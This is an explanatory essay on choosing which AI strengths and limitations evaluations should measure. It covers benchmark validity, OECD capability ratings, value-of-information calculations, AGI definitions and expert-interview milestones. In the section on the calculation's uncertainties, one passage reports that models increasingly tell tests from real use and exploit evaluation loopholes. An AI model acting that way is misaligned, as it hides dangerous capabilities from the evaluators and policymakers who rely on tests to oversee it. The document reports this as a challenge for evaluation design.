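# Choosing Which AI Strengths and Limitations Evaluations Should Measure

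## What an AI evaluation measures and why its target must be chosen

An AI evaluation is a planned procedure for finding out what an AI system can do or tends to do. Developers run evaluations to compare a new system with older ones and to judge whether it is safe to release. Companies run them to see whether a system can take over some of their work. Governments have begun to require them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) note in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* that the European Union's AI Act refers to standard tests in several key provisions.

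Any one evaluation covers a small part of what AI systems can and cannot do. A test of school mathematics does not measure whether a system can negotiate a contract or repair a pump. Someone therefore has to decide what to test, and the decision matters more when governments want the results to inform policy over years or decades, because they cannot easily collect missing measurements later.

### From task to score to claim

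The most common tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare AI systems. A well-known one, GSM8K, tests large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on word problems from school mathematics. In a problem of this type, a baker might fill 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sell 70 rolls, and the model must work out how many remain. A program compares the model's answer with the stored solution, 26, and counts a success if they match exactly. The score is the share of successes. People then infer a claim from the score, in this case that the model can do multi-step mathematical reasoning.

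Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) use GSM8K in *Measuring what Matters* to illustrate validity, the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. They judge GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics questions, but claims about logical reasoning in general are harder to support. The benchmark's creators say that its difficulty comes partly from reading comprehension, so a model can misread and fail a problem it could otherwise have solved. Scores also depend on arithmetic, so the creators gave their own model a calculator to remove that factor.

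A score depends on much more than the questions. Carro and colleagues divide an evaluation into seven elements, which apply to the school-mathematics case as follows.

| Element | What the evaluator has to settle | In the GSM8K example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Which capability to test, and for what purpose | Multi-step mathematical reasoning, to compare models |
| Task | The form of the answer, the number of steps and of exchanges | A short free answer to a word problem |
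| Evaluated subject | The exact system, its settings, tools and computing budget | A particular model, with or without a calculator |
| System inputs | Where the questions come from and how the prompt presents them | Problems that annotators wrote from scratch |
| Evaluation instance | What counts as a good answer, and who judges it | Correctness; the stored solutions make a judge unnecessary |
| Measurement | The formula for the score and the standard of comparison | Share of exact matches, next to other models' scores |
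| Result analysis | How certain the result is, and where the system fails | Several runs with standard deviations, but no study of errors |

The row on the evaluated subject is easy to overlook. Evaluators almost never test a model on its own. It runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions during the test, and evaluators put varying effort into elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and training that bring out its best performance. Two teams can therefore test the same model and get different scores. The standard of comparison also varies. The most informative one for outsiders is often a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same tasks under stated conditions, but only 32.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared their results with one.

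Carro and colleagues intend their framework as a description of evaluations, and it does not tell anyone which target to pick.

### Four readings of one score

Suppose a model solves 95 out of 100 word problems. People may take this to show that the model succeeds on these tasks, has a general ability, is useful in real work, or affects society. These four claims need quite different evidence.

Success on these tasks is the most modest of them, but even that depends partly on chance. If the 100 problems are a random draw from a larger stock, the score has a margin of about four points either way. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of benchmarks included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results.

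Reading the score as a general ability assumes that the tasks represent a much larger set. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), researchers mostly report benchmark results as though they were the capabilities themselves. Bean and colleagues give an example where the assumption fails. AIME, a mathematics exam, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Success on it would not predict how well a language model handles larger numbers.

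Inferring ability from performance on test tasks is safer with humans than with AI systems. *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* (2021), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), explains that people who design tests for humans assume that all test takers share the basic features of human intelligence. An examiner need not check that a law student knows that people cannot be in two places at once. An AI system may have acquired its expertise without such common sense, so evaluators have to test for that too.

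High test scores do not establish that AI is useful in real work. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* (2025) grants that ChatGPT can outperform most students on tests like PISA, the OECD's international assessment of 15-year-olds, but whether AI can control a rowdy classroom or tile a roof remains open. The report also asks whether the 0.893 that OpenAI's o1 model scored on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark, means that AI is ready for use throughout the economy, and concludes that nobody really knows. Benchmarks seldom help answer this question because few of them contain real work. In the review by Bean and colleagues, fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query to answer a question. Others used partly realistic tasks, such as carrying out real people's shopping requests on a mock website.

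Effects on society are the hardest to infer from a score, because prices, laws and habits also shape the consequences of a useful system. Carro and colleagues separate these questions from capability evaluations. Impact evaluations measure what happens once people use a system in real settings. They usually involve human subjects and treat the AI's help as an intervention, much as a medical trial treats a drug. In *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025), the OECD similarly says that its ratings can show where AI could technically perform key tasks in a job, but not that it will replace the people who do them.

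But the modest reading of a test score is not enough for policymakers. A labour ministry needs to know about work, not how many word problems a model solved. An evaluation for the ministry must start with the broader claim and find tasks that provide evidence for or against it. Where a capability test cannot fully support the claim, the evaluator should say what other evidence is needed.

### Strengths, limitations and uneven abilities

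A capability is something a system does reliably when it is given the task and suitable tools. A strength is a capability that matters because it is useful or dangerous. A limitation is something useful or dangerous that current systems cannot do, or cannot do reliably or affordably.

Reliability and cost are important parts of these definitions. Bean and colleagues describe an experiment in which Phuong and colleagues gave models the same tasks repeatedly. The highest scores came from answers the models were unlikely to produce. Someone who looked only at the best attempt would record a strength, even though a business that needed the right answer every time would find the same performance a limitation.

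A breakthrough is an advance that reduces a limitation enough to change what people can do with AI. An improvement from one success in twenty to nineteen in twenty is a breakthrough whether it takes three years or happens overnight. For a government, the main difference is that the slower improvement gives more warning.

AI abilities do not all improve together. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) coined the phrase "jagged frontier" for this unevenness, and the OECD illustrates it with language models' broad factual knowledge and limited formal reasoning. In its late 2024 ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, language models were at level 3 for language but level 1 for problem-solving, where older systems that follow explicit symbolic rules reached level 2. The highest rating any system received for creativity was level 3, which went to systems such as AlphaZero, built by Google to play board games.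 The OECD had not yet assessed the "reasoning models" that companies released around the turn of 2025, so these ratings are a poor guide to current abilities.

AI strengths and limitations also change over time. In 2021 the OECD listed understanding basic language among the skills that healthy adults share and AI systems do not necessarily have. In 2025 it credited language models with human-like language. It expects AI abilities to keep advancing at different rates, up to and including any future system with general intelligence. The record so far gives little reason to doubt this forecast.

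Part of the unevenness comes from what people find remarkable. Adults differ widely in mathematics but hardly at all in crossing a cluttered room, so psychologists rarely test adults for the second skill, and lists of human skills often omit it. Yet crossing the room can be harder for a machine than mathematics. Machines have also had trouble combining skills. People understand a sentence and recognise the object it describes without effort, but most AI systems of 2021 were each trained for one narrow task and could not combine such skills.

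A single score is therefore not enough. Suppose a law firm tests two systems on drafting contracts and on finding errors in them. The first scores 90 on drafting and 30 on finding errors, while the second scores 60 on both. Both average 60, but the firm could let the first system draft and have a person do the checking, and it might have no use for the second. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a ranking by one number is easy to act on, but argue that understanding when and why models fail is often much more important. Bean and colleagues also advise measuring the components of a broad ability separately, though they accept that a combined score can help where no single measure is adequate.

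### Why the choice of target matters

Abilities that vary this much would require many tests, and good tests are expensive. Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but Bean and colleagues warn that the format can be gamed and rarely resembles real use. Free-text answers come closer to real use but cost more to judge. In a chapter of the 2021 OECD volume, Eva Baker and Harry O'Neil write that trustworthy human rating involves a scoring guide that other experts have tried out, training on practice examples, and checks that raters agree with an expert standard, with one another and with their own earlier judgements. They advise training more raters than the work needs, because some will probably not qualify.

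Whole evaluation programmes are also slow. The OECD worked for five years on rating scales that draw largely on existing tests. The work involved a core group of 30 specialists and then 25 reviewers. The OECD planned to start developing its own tests only in 2027.

Under these pressures, test makers tend to measure whatever is easy to score. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% used exact matching at least in part and 40.7% used nothing else, while 13% used human ratings. About one in eight took its questions solely from existing datasets. The review covers only six leading research conferences up to 2024 and misses tests that companies publish without peer review. Agreement between two reviewers coding the same paper was also only moderate. However, the overall preference for easy scoring is too strong for either weakness to explain.

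The same bias affects which abilities have tests at all. The OECD reports that language and vision have decades of benchmarks, while social interaction and creativity lack formal assessments, so experts rely on their own judgement. A government that relied on existing tests would learn a lot about AI's language ability but very little about its social skill, and might easily assume that untested abilities are no cause for concern.

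This problem is more serious because AI probably improves faster at abilities that are easy to score. Benchmarks influence which improvements researchers consider useful, so researchers put more effort into those abilities. Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education, made a related point about schools in 2021 when he said that the things that are easy to teach and test have also become easy to automate. If that holds for AI research too, the limitations that last longest will often be the ones without a good test.

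Convenient tests also become saturated, which means the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. Baker and O'Neil therefore recommend that anyone who wants to follow progress over time start with tasks that AI currently does badly. This is a strong reason for a long-term evaluation to concentrate on limitations, but there are still very many to choose from. Existing practice is a poor guide to that choice. Carro and colleagues observe that it is among the main influences on what evaluators choose to do, and that it may not fit what decision-makers need to know.

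The OECD raised the question of what AI evaluations should measure in its project AI and the Future of Skills. It launched the project in 2019 to find out which human capabilities will remain too difficult for AI and robots over the next few decades, and what education people will therefore need. The project has since published its capability indicators, and the OECD has mapped them to occupations in *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026). For 2026, the OECD planned a first attempt to anticipate breakthroughs. Its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* lists updating the indicators and linking them to job tasks as the year's two priorities.

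In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) consider which AI advances to monitor for early warning. They argue that projects tracking AI progress don't systematically try to identify which markers matter most, even though time and attention for tracking are limited. They propose having experts map which advances depend on which, then monitoring the few that would make many others possible.

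Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that their method requires someone to have already chosen the event of concern, and it doesn't help with that choice. So the work has to start with the decisions policymakers face and the questions whose answers could change those decisions. Evaluators can then list the strengths and limitations that bear on those questions and check that each supposed limitation is real, since a faulty test can make a capable system look weak. It makes sense to rank the limitations only after this check, according to what would change if someone overcame them. Five are strong candidates for the top of the ranking and deserve separate examination: learning after training, reliable work on long tasks, research, physical work, and help with severe misuse such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Finally, evaluators have to maintain their measurements, because a measurement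 meant to inform policy for decades must remain useful as AI systems change.

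## Deciding which policy questions the evaluation should answer

A policy question is worth an evaluation if different answers would lead someone to act differently. "How intelligent is AI?" is a poor question because no ministry has one plan for a high answer and another for a low one. "Will AI be able to do most of a junior accountant's work by 2032?" is much better, since a ministry that expected a yes would probably fund fewer places on accountancy courses. A good question also has a specific decision-maker and a date by which they need the answer.

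Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018) set out a research agenda full of policy questions when few scholars worked on them. Dafoe splits the field into three parts and compares them to building a city. Studying the technical landscape is like studying the price and strength of steel, studying AI politics is like finding out what developers, residents and businesses want, and studying ideal governance is like drawing up the best plan for the city. Evaluations belong mainly to research on the technical landscape, where Dafoe asks which capabilities are most important to track. He deliberately doesn't rank his questions, but suggests that a question is more likely to be important if it directly informs an urgent policy decision.

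A more recent list comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly established in 2025. In a preliminary report published in July 2026, the panel's 40 members say they cannot yet draw confident conclusions about whether AI's productivity gains on single tasks will add up to gains for whole economies, how far AI raises the risk of deliberately created pandemics, or how well existing governance measures work. However, even a large gap in knowledge may not affect any decision. The General Assembly also limited the panel to non-military matters, so a government that relied only on the panel's list would miss questions about armed forces.

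### Six groups of decisions and their lead times

Most decisions that depend on AI abilities fall into six groups. They differ widely in lead time, the time between starting work on a policy and the policy taking effect. The lead times below are rough estimates based on the steps involved, and a government should replace them with its own.

| Decision | Finding about AI that could change it | Rough lead time |
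|---|---|---|
| What schools and colleges teach, and how they train teachers | Which skills AI will still lack when today's pupils start work | 5 to 15 years |
| Unemployment insurance, retraining and taxes on work | Whether AI can do whole jobs reliably and cheaply, or only parts of them | 2 to 5 years |
| Safeguards on AI models | Whether a model gives a novice real help with an attack | Weeks or months for one release; 1 to 3 years for a law |
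| Security of software, infrastructure and public health | How well AI finds and exploits weaknesses | Weeks to patch a program; 5 years or more to replace old systems |
| Public research funding | Which limitations will persist without public money, and which research AI can speed up | 1 to 2 years to award grants; often 10 to see results |
| International agreements | Whether countries can check one another's systems, and how soon dangerous abilities might arrive | 2 to 10 years |

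Education has the longest lead time because pupils take so long to reach the labour market. A child who starts school at six in 2026 will turn 18 in 2038.

Current scores are less useful for policies that take a long time to enact. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites research in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that pace continued for the two years a labour law might take to come into effect, leading systems could by then complete such tasks that were 11 to 64 times as long. The people drafting the law therefore need to know which limitations are likely to last. A safety team that has to approve a release next month mostly needs to know what the model can do now.

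Test results on cybersecurity quickly changed a release decision in early 2026. AI developers found that their newest models could discover serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The developers withheld these models from the public and gave access to selected organisations, which could use them for defence. According to the panel, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

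Capability tests are less decisive for labour policy. The panel contrasts Danish data, which show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages, with a 2025 finding by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that employment of young American workers in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms. It also describes a large survey in which economists and other experts forecast growth under several scenarios of AI progress. The vast majority of their disagreement was between people who assumed the same AI abilities, so better capability tests would do little to settle it. A labour ministry should still find out what AI can do, but it may learn more from pairing a modest evaluation with good data on hiring and wages.

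Evaluations could help countries reach international agreements on AI. Dafoe conjectures that countries are more likely to cooperate if they agree on what compliance means, can verify it quickly and publicly, and can predict that AI's near-term capabilities will not be transformative. He thought in 2018 that AI compared badly with other fields on all these points. A shared test could define compliance, and inspectors could run it on another country's systems. Evidence about which limitations persist would help a country estimate how much time it would have if a rival broke the agreement. But shared evidence is slow to arrive. The General Assembly created its scientific panel in 2025, and the United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027. Any negotiation that might build on the report would come later.

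### What a test is worth

The value of information is the expected result of deciding after a test minus the expected result of deciding without it. An expected result is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is.

Suppose a government believes there is a 20% chance that AI will overcome, within five years, a limitation that now protects a large group of office workers. If that happened and the government were unprepared, the damage would cost 100 units. A retraining scheme would cost 10 units and prevent all the damage. Without a test, the government can expect to lose 10 units if it prepares and 20 if it does not (20% of 100), so it should prepare.

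Now suppose evaluators offer a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It gives a warning 80% of the time when AI systems are going to overcome the limitation, and 10% of the time when they aren't. The government would prepare only after a warning, so there are four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, and the limitation falls | 20% × 80% = 16% | 10 | 1.6 |
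| Warning, but the limitation lasts | 80% × 10% = 8% | 10 | 0.8 |
| No warning, but the limitation falls | 20% × 20% = 4% | 100 | 4.0 |
| No warning, and the limitation lasts | 80% × 90% = 72% | 0 | 0 |

The test lowers the expected loss from 10 to 6.4, so it is worth 3.6. If it costs more than that, the government should skip it and start retraining people. Even a perfect test would be worth only 8, because the government would still pay 10 in the 20% of cases where the limitation goes away.

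The test has value because it can change the government's decision. Preparing makes sense when the chance of the limitation falling is above 10%, since 10% of 100 equals the cost of preparing. A warning raises the government's estimate from 20% to 67%, and the absence of a warning lowers it to about 5%, where preparing no longer makes sense. If the government had started at 1%, a warning would have raised its estimate only to 7.5%, so it would not prepare either way and the test would have no value. The test would also have no value if the government had started at 50%, because its estimate would still be 18% without a warning and it would prepare regardless.

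With these costs, the test is useful only if the starting chance is between about 1.4% and 33%. Its value is highest, at 6.3, when the starting chance is exactly 10% and the government has no reason to prefer either option.

Dafoe's advice on choosing what to forecast overlaps with this calculation. He wants indicators that matter for the economy, security or later technical progress, with sensitivity and specificity both close to 100%. Each indicator should be clear enough that nobody will later dispute whether AI has reached it, and it should not largely duplicate another. He warns against relying on targets with less than a 1% chance of being reached, and says forecasters learn most from those with a chance near 50%.

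That last piece of advice suits people who want to improve their forecasts, but it can mislead those who have a decision to make. They gain most from testing where the decision is finely balanced, which depends on costs as well as probability. If being unprepared cost 1,000 instead of 100, the same test would be worth 6.9 at a starting chance of 1%. A government can therefore be right to pay for tests for rare but extreme harms, such as help with biological weapons, even if it expects them to find nothing.

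### Where the calculation needs care

All the probabilities in the example are guesses. Cremer and Whittlestone point out that experts surveyed about when AI will reach important capabilities disagree substantially, and that the surveys can't be used to tell which experts are more accurate. They also warn that numbers can create a false sense of certainty when the question is very broad. This is a good reason to use ranges. If a government's advisers put the chance anywhere between 3% and 30%, the test in the example is useful at every value in that range, so they don't need to agree on a figure. If their estimates run from 40% to 90%, the government can skip the test and prepare.

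The accuracy of the test is also uncertain, and this problem is harder. If the sensitivity in the example were below 60%, the test would be worthless, because the lack of a warning would not be reassuring enough to stop preparing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Evaluators can't easily tell how much sensitivity they lose this way. In 2025, several companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

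The example also gives the government only two options, but real governments can create others. Suppose a pilot scheme would cost 3 and reduce the damage from 100 to 30. Choosing the pilot without a test would lower the expected loss to 9, which would reduce the value of the test from 3.6 to 3.1. Cheap partial measures often reduce the need for evidence, so officials should look for them before commissioning an expensive evaluation.

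Research sometimes reveals a better option than the ones being considered. For example, a ministry might be deciding whether schools should allow or ban chatbots. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes a 2025 randomised trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. In mathematics practice, students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than students without AI, and students with a tutoring system that gave guided hints did 127% better. In a later assessment, the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed, and the guided system reduced this harm. If the ministry had judged the trial's value in advance only by whether it would help them choose between allowing and banning chatbots, it would have missed the main benefit, which was evidence that the design of the tool matters. The trial also raised the question of whether people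 keep their skills after working with AI, which future evaluations could examine.

Nobody can calculate the value of answering a question they have not thought of. Dafoe gives two historical examples of how poorly people foresee which advances will matter. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that men would not fly for fifty years, but the two of them built their aeroplane two years later. After Fleming discovered penicillin, about ten years passed before a major funder recognised that it deserved serious investment. Dafoe concludes that researchers should pay attention to a broad range of capabilities. An evaluation programme can do so by tying most of its tests to known decisions and reserving part of its budget for open-ended tests. Without open-ended tests, the programme would only confirm or correct concerns that officials already had.

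### Whose decisions count

The costs in the example also depend on whose losses the government includes. The treasury pays for retraining, but workers bear most of the damage if the government is unprepared. If officials count only the damage to the public budget, and put it at 40 instead of 100, the expected loss from not preparing falls to 8. That is less than the 10 that preparation costs, so the best choice without a test changes from preparing to doing nothing, even though the officials have learned nothing new about AI.

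Relatively few people currently make such choices. Private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that these firms consequently make many decisions about safeguards, access and release. It also cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Their priorities may well differ. Between 7 and 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak Tigrinya, and machine translation into that language has turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" in a sentence about a patient's treatment. A health ministry there might reasonably consider reliable translation more important to test than advanced mathematics.

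Cremer and Whittlestone argue for public participation on grounds of fairness and accuracy. They say that a small, powerful group with a narrow perspective largely shapes AI's effects, while the people affected have less information and little control. Members of the public also know things that developers don't, because they use the systems or live with the results. They often learn the subject quickly enough to contribute, and the errors of a diverse group tend to cancel out. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest established methods such as citizen juries, deliberative polls and scenario exercises, and point to Taiwan, where an open consultation on complex technology policy drew wide engagement.

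Organisers sometimes use a consultation to legitimise a technology they have already chosen. Researchers find it hard to compare methods because each study judges success against different goals. Elected governments have not yet worked out how much weight to give the results.

In Cremer and Whittlestone's method, experts first identify early warning signs, and the public then debates them. They suggest that citizens might also help choose the events of concern at the start, but only as future work. This earlier role matters more for choosing what to evaluate, because whoever picks the events largely determines what evaluators test. Dafoe, for example, says he concentrates on extreme risks partly because he is writing for people who prioritise extreme stakes. He also argues that risks are often more urgent to anticipate than opportunities, and that markets are less likely to deal with them.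 These are sensible reasons, but a jury of nurses or farm workers might put other questions first.

A workable division of labor is for the public to judge which outcomes matter and how bad they would be, and for experts to estimate how likely those outcomes are and how well a test could detect them. Consulting the public takes time, which is no obstacle for a school curriculum planned ten years ahead. But a company that has three weeks to decide on safeguards can't convene a citizen jury, so the public would have to set priorities for such decisions well in advance.

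### Acting on thin evidence or waiting for better

Even when everyone agrees on the question, policymakers have to decide how long to wait for an answer. In their safety report, Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Acting early may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious damage. The UN panel describes the same dilemma and considers it serious but not insurmountable. The panel's support is not fully independent, because Yoshua Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the panel, and the panel cites the report on this point.

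Neither group recommends specific policies. UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further at the launch of the panel's report, telling governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026).

The advice not to wait is sound when lead times are long and preparation is cheap. The retraining example assumed that the test result would arrive early enough for the scheme to prevent all the damage. Suppose instead that a scheme started after the result would come too late to prevent 30 of the 100 in damage. The expected loss with the test is then 11.2, compared with 10 for preparing at once, so the government should not wait, even though the test is as accurate as before. Preparing at once has the lower expected loss whenever the unavoidable damage exceeds 22.5. But if the limitation had only a 1% chance of being overcome, preparing at once would cost ten times the expected damage, so the advice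 is poor for measures that are expensive, hard to reverse and unlikely to be needed.

Cremer and Whittlestone also lean towards acting early, and would rather overspend slightly on monitoring false alarms than miss an important development. This preference is easy to accept for monitoring, which costs little, but it doesn't justify expensive policies on the same evidence. Their approach also assumes some delay between a warning sign and its consequences, and they acknowledge that this delay could be very short.

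Governments can ease the dilemma by doing the cheap parts of a policy early and delaying the expensive ones. A labour ministry could draft its retraining law and train the instructors while evaluators are still working, and commit large sums only after a warning. It could also agree beforehand which result would trigger which action, as AI developers do when they set capability thresholds, to avoid losing time to arguments afterwards. Evaluators can help by testing for abilities that tend to come before the one that matters. Dependency maps are meant to identify these earlier abilities.

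The date of the decision also limits which tests evaluators can use. Mila, the Quebec AI institute, reports that the panel's next annual report will inform a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027. Evaluators who want to influence that meeting have only a few months and will have to rely mostly on existing tests, while those informing a school curriculum for the 2030s have time to develop new ones.

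## Listing the strengths and limitations that could be measured

Once a government has settled which decisions an evaluation should inform, it needs a list of candidate strengths and limitations. People usually draw up such lists by starting from a catalogue of human abilities, asking experts what AI lacks, collecting samples of real work, or imagining a harm and working out what abilities an AI system would need to cause it.

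The methods produce very different entries. For AI in care homes, someone using a catalogue of human abilities would propose testing social interaction, while an expert might say that AI lacks common sense. A sample of real work might involve summarising a night nurse's notes so that the day shift misses nothing important. Someone thinking about harm might ask whether a chatbot could persuade a confused resident to reveal her bank details. A government that used only one method would probably miss most of the others' entries.

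### Human abilities as a starting point

The OECD built its AI Capability Indicators on human abilities. As the OECD explains in *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a modern economy contains thousands or tens of thousands of distinct work tasks, but people perform them with a fairly small number of basic abilities. Human abilities also change little over time, so a scale that ends at human performance stays usable while AI improves.

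The OECD chose nine abilities and gave each a five-level scale. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as retrieving web pages in Google Search. Level 5 means AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The levels in between differ in kind. In manipulation, for example, a robot arm that works in a tightly controlled factory is at level 2. One that could handle objects of varying shape and weight in a moderately cluttered, changing space would be at level 3.

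The OECD's experts placed AI on a scale using formal tests, supplemented by competitions, studies of individual systems and their own judgement. Some outside reviewers then assessed whether the nine abilities covered enough, and others each checked one scale in their own field.

The ratings describe the state of the art in November 2024. The reasons in the table come from the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*.

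| Ability | Level | What held AI systems back |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Weak analytical reasoning, and hallucination (presenting false information as fact) |
| Creativity | 3 | Language models produced little that differed substantially from existing human knowledge |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | No step-by-step learning from interaction with the world |
| Vision | 3 | Large changes in lighting or in the objects to be recognised |
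| Social interaction | 2 | Chatbots had limited social perception; social robots were poor at solving problems |
| Problem solving | 2 | Language models were too brittle; symbolic systems excelled only in narrow fields |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Difficulty judging their own knowledge and using unfamiliar information |
| Manipulation | 2 | Clutter and changing surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Tasks with several steps, and reliable work alongside people |

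Each rating describes the best systems in one field, and no single system had this whole profile. Quite different systems sometimes share a level. For example, GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and Sony's robot dog AIBO both received a 2 for social interaction. GPT-4o had a strong memory for social information but no body, while AIBO had a body and basic perception but was much weaker at solving problems.

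The ratings are also old. The OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026, but its project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, listed no revised ratings in June 2026. The indicators are still in beta, and the OECD has promised a full version after it receives feedback. The age of the ratings doesn't matter to anyone who uses the nine abilities only as a checklist.

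Comparing levels between scales is risky even for 2024. The OECD acknowledges that its method pushed every rating to 2 or 3, because its experts put the steps that AI had already taken at the bottom of each scale and the remaining steps at the top. A 3 in vision and a 3 in language therefore don't mean that AI was equally close to human ability in both. The experts also disagreed about when AI would overcome hallucination. The knowledge scale puts the solution at level 5, while the metacognition scale puts critical evaluation of knowledge at level 3. Some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts.

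Even the rule for awarding a level is unclear. The *Overview* requires AI to reliably have most aspects of the ability described at that level. *Constructing a framework* states that a rating means AI can reproduce all aspects up to that level, although a particular system may lack some. Language models barely qualified for level 3 in language under the "most" rule, so the "all" rule would probably have put them at level 2. These problems make the levels a weak basis for policy, but they affect the list of abilities much less.

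*A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, 2025) also starts from human psychology. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as deep as those of a well-educated person. It makes this definition measurable by using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which rests on more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. If people who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well on tests of general knowledge, for example, psychologists may conclude that both tests draw on one broader ability.

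One definition of AGI has ten components: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. Each contributes 10% of an overall score, and 100% means AGI. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) reports scores of 27% for GPT-4 and 58% for GPT-5.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, criticizes the equal weights with the example of a system that scores 90% on speed but zero on storing new memories. Its speed would add nine points to the total, although few people would call a system generally intelligent if it kept nothing from one session to the next. Reynolds adds that many models do score zero on memory and make up for it with long inputs or external search. A plain average hides such a gap, since a system that scored 90% on nine components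 and zero on the tenth would still average 81%. Its total would be zero under a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* proposes replacing the plain average for a similar reason.

Hendrycks and co-authors deliberately left out physical skills. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares their components with a psychological catalogue of 16 broad abilities, including touch, smell and movement, and notes that they excluded six physical or sensory ones. Excluding them makes sense for a definition of digital intelligence, but a labour ministry that adopted their list would have no entry for most of a plumber's work. The OECD's list has two entries for physical skills, manipulation and robotic intelligence.

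In March 2026, Google DeepMind published another catalogue, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, by Galatzer-Levy, Morris and colleagues. It divides general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties, which Endigest, a service that publishes AI-written summaries, lists as perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. According to Endigest, evaluators would test AI on each faculty, give the same tasks to a representative sample of people, and find where the AI falls in the range of human scores. This is more informative than a pass mark because it distinguishes an AI that does better than half of all adults from one that does better than 99% of them. However, a ministry that wants to compare AI with accountants would need scores from accountants.

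The framework came without a full set of tests, and Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced it together with a public competition to build them. In his newsletter, Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark welcomed the attempt to design a set of tests where outperforming humans on every one would be meaningful. He also observed that people tend to notice everything wrong with a test once AI has saturated it.

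All three catalogues share a weakness because they come from psychology. Factor analysis depends on differences between people, so it cannot detect an ability that nearly everyone has to the same degree, such as crossing a cluttered room. A machine may also have one ability without others that accompany it in people, as Reynolds's example shows, so evaluators have to test them separately.

### Asking experts what AI lacks

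Experts who build or study AI can name limitations of AI that no catalogue of human abilities contains. From 2019 to early 2020, Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 researchers about the limitations of deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks behind most modern AI. More than half worked in machine learning or computer science, and the rest included philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists. Her questions included what deep learning would never be able to do and why nobody could yet automate writing the discussion section of a scientific paper.

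The interviewees named 40 limitations. *Canaries in Technology Mines* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2020) reworded them as milestones, meaning abilities that AI had yet to achieve. Its table has 34 entries, ranging from correct grammar to conscious experience. Six show how differently the entries have aged.

| Milestone | What it requires | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Building and analysing correct sentences | Chatbots do this routinely |
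| Mathematical reasoning | Finding and developing proofs | In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote proofs that earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| Visual question answering | Answering open questions about an image | Possible for many images, but GPT-5 scored only 40 out of 100 on visual processing in the Hendrycks test |
| Uncertainty estimation | Representing different kinds of uncertainty | In late 2024 the OECD found that language models could monitor their understanding but struggled to evaluate their own knowledge |
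| Continual learning | Learning as new data arrives | The OECD had found no AI agents that learned step by step from the world; in 2025 many models still scored zero on storing memories |
| Conscious perception | Experiencing the world from a first-person perspective | There is no agreed test |

Grammar stopped being a serious limitation soon after the interviews, which ended a few months before OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that wrote fluent English. Evaluators using an old list should therefore check that each limitation still holds before paying for a test. Nobody knows how to test another entry, conscious perception. The OECD drafted an indicator of consciousness too, but left it out of the version it released. Governments may have good reasons to care whether AI is conscious, but listing conscious perception will not help them find out.

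Interviews record experts' reasons, which surveys that collect only dates and probabilities don't. But the resulting list depends heavily on who is interviewed. Of Cremer's 25 interviewees, 23 were white men, and she carried out and analysed all the interviews herself. Cremer and Whittlestone warn that machine-learning researchers may overrate the importance of their own specialities, and that people from other fields may not know what current systems can do. They also kept each interviewee's preferred terms, so two entries may describe the same problem. For instance, "representation" closely resembles "variable binding", the ability to attach symbols to what a system has learned.

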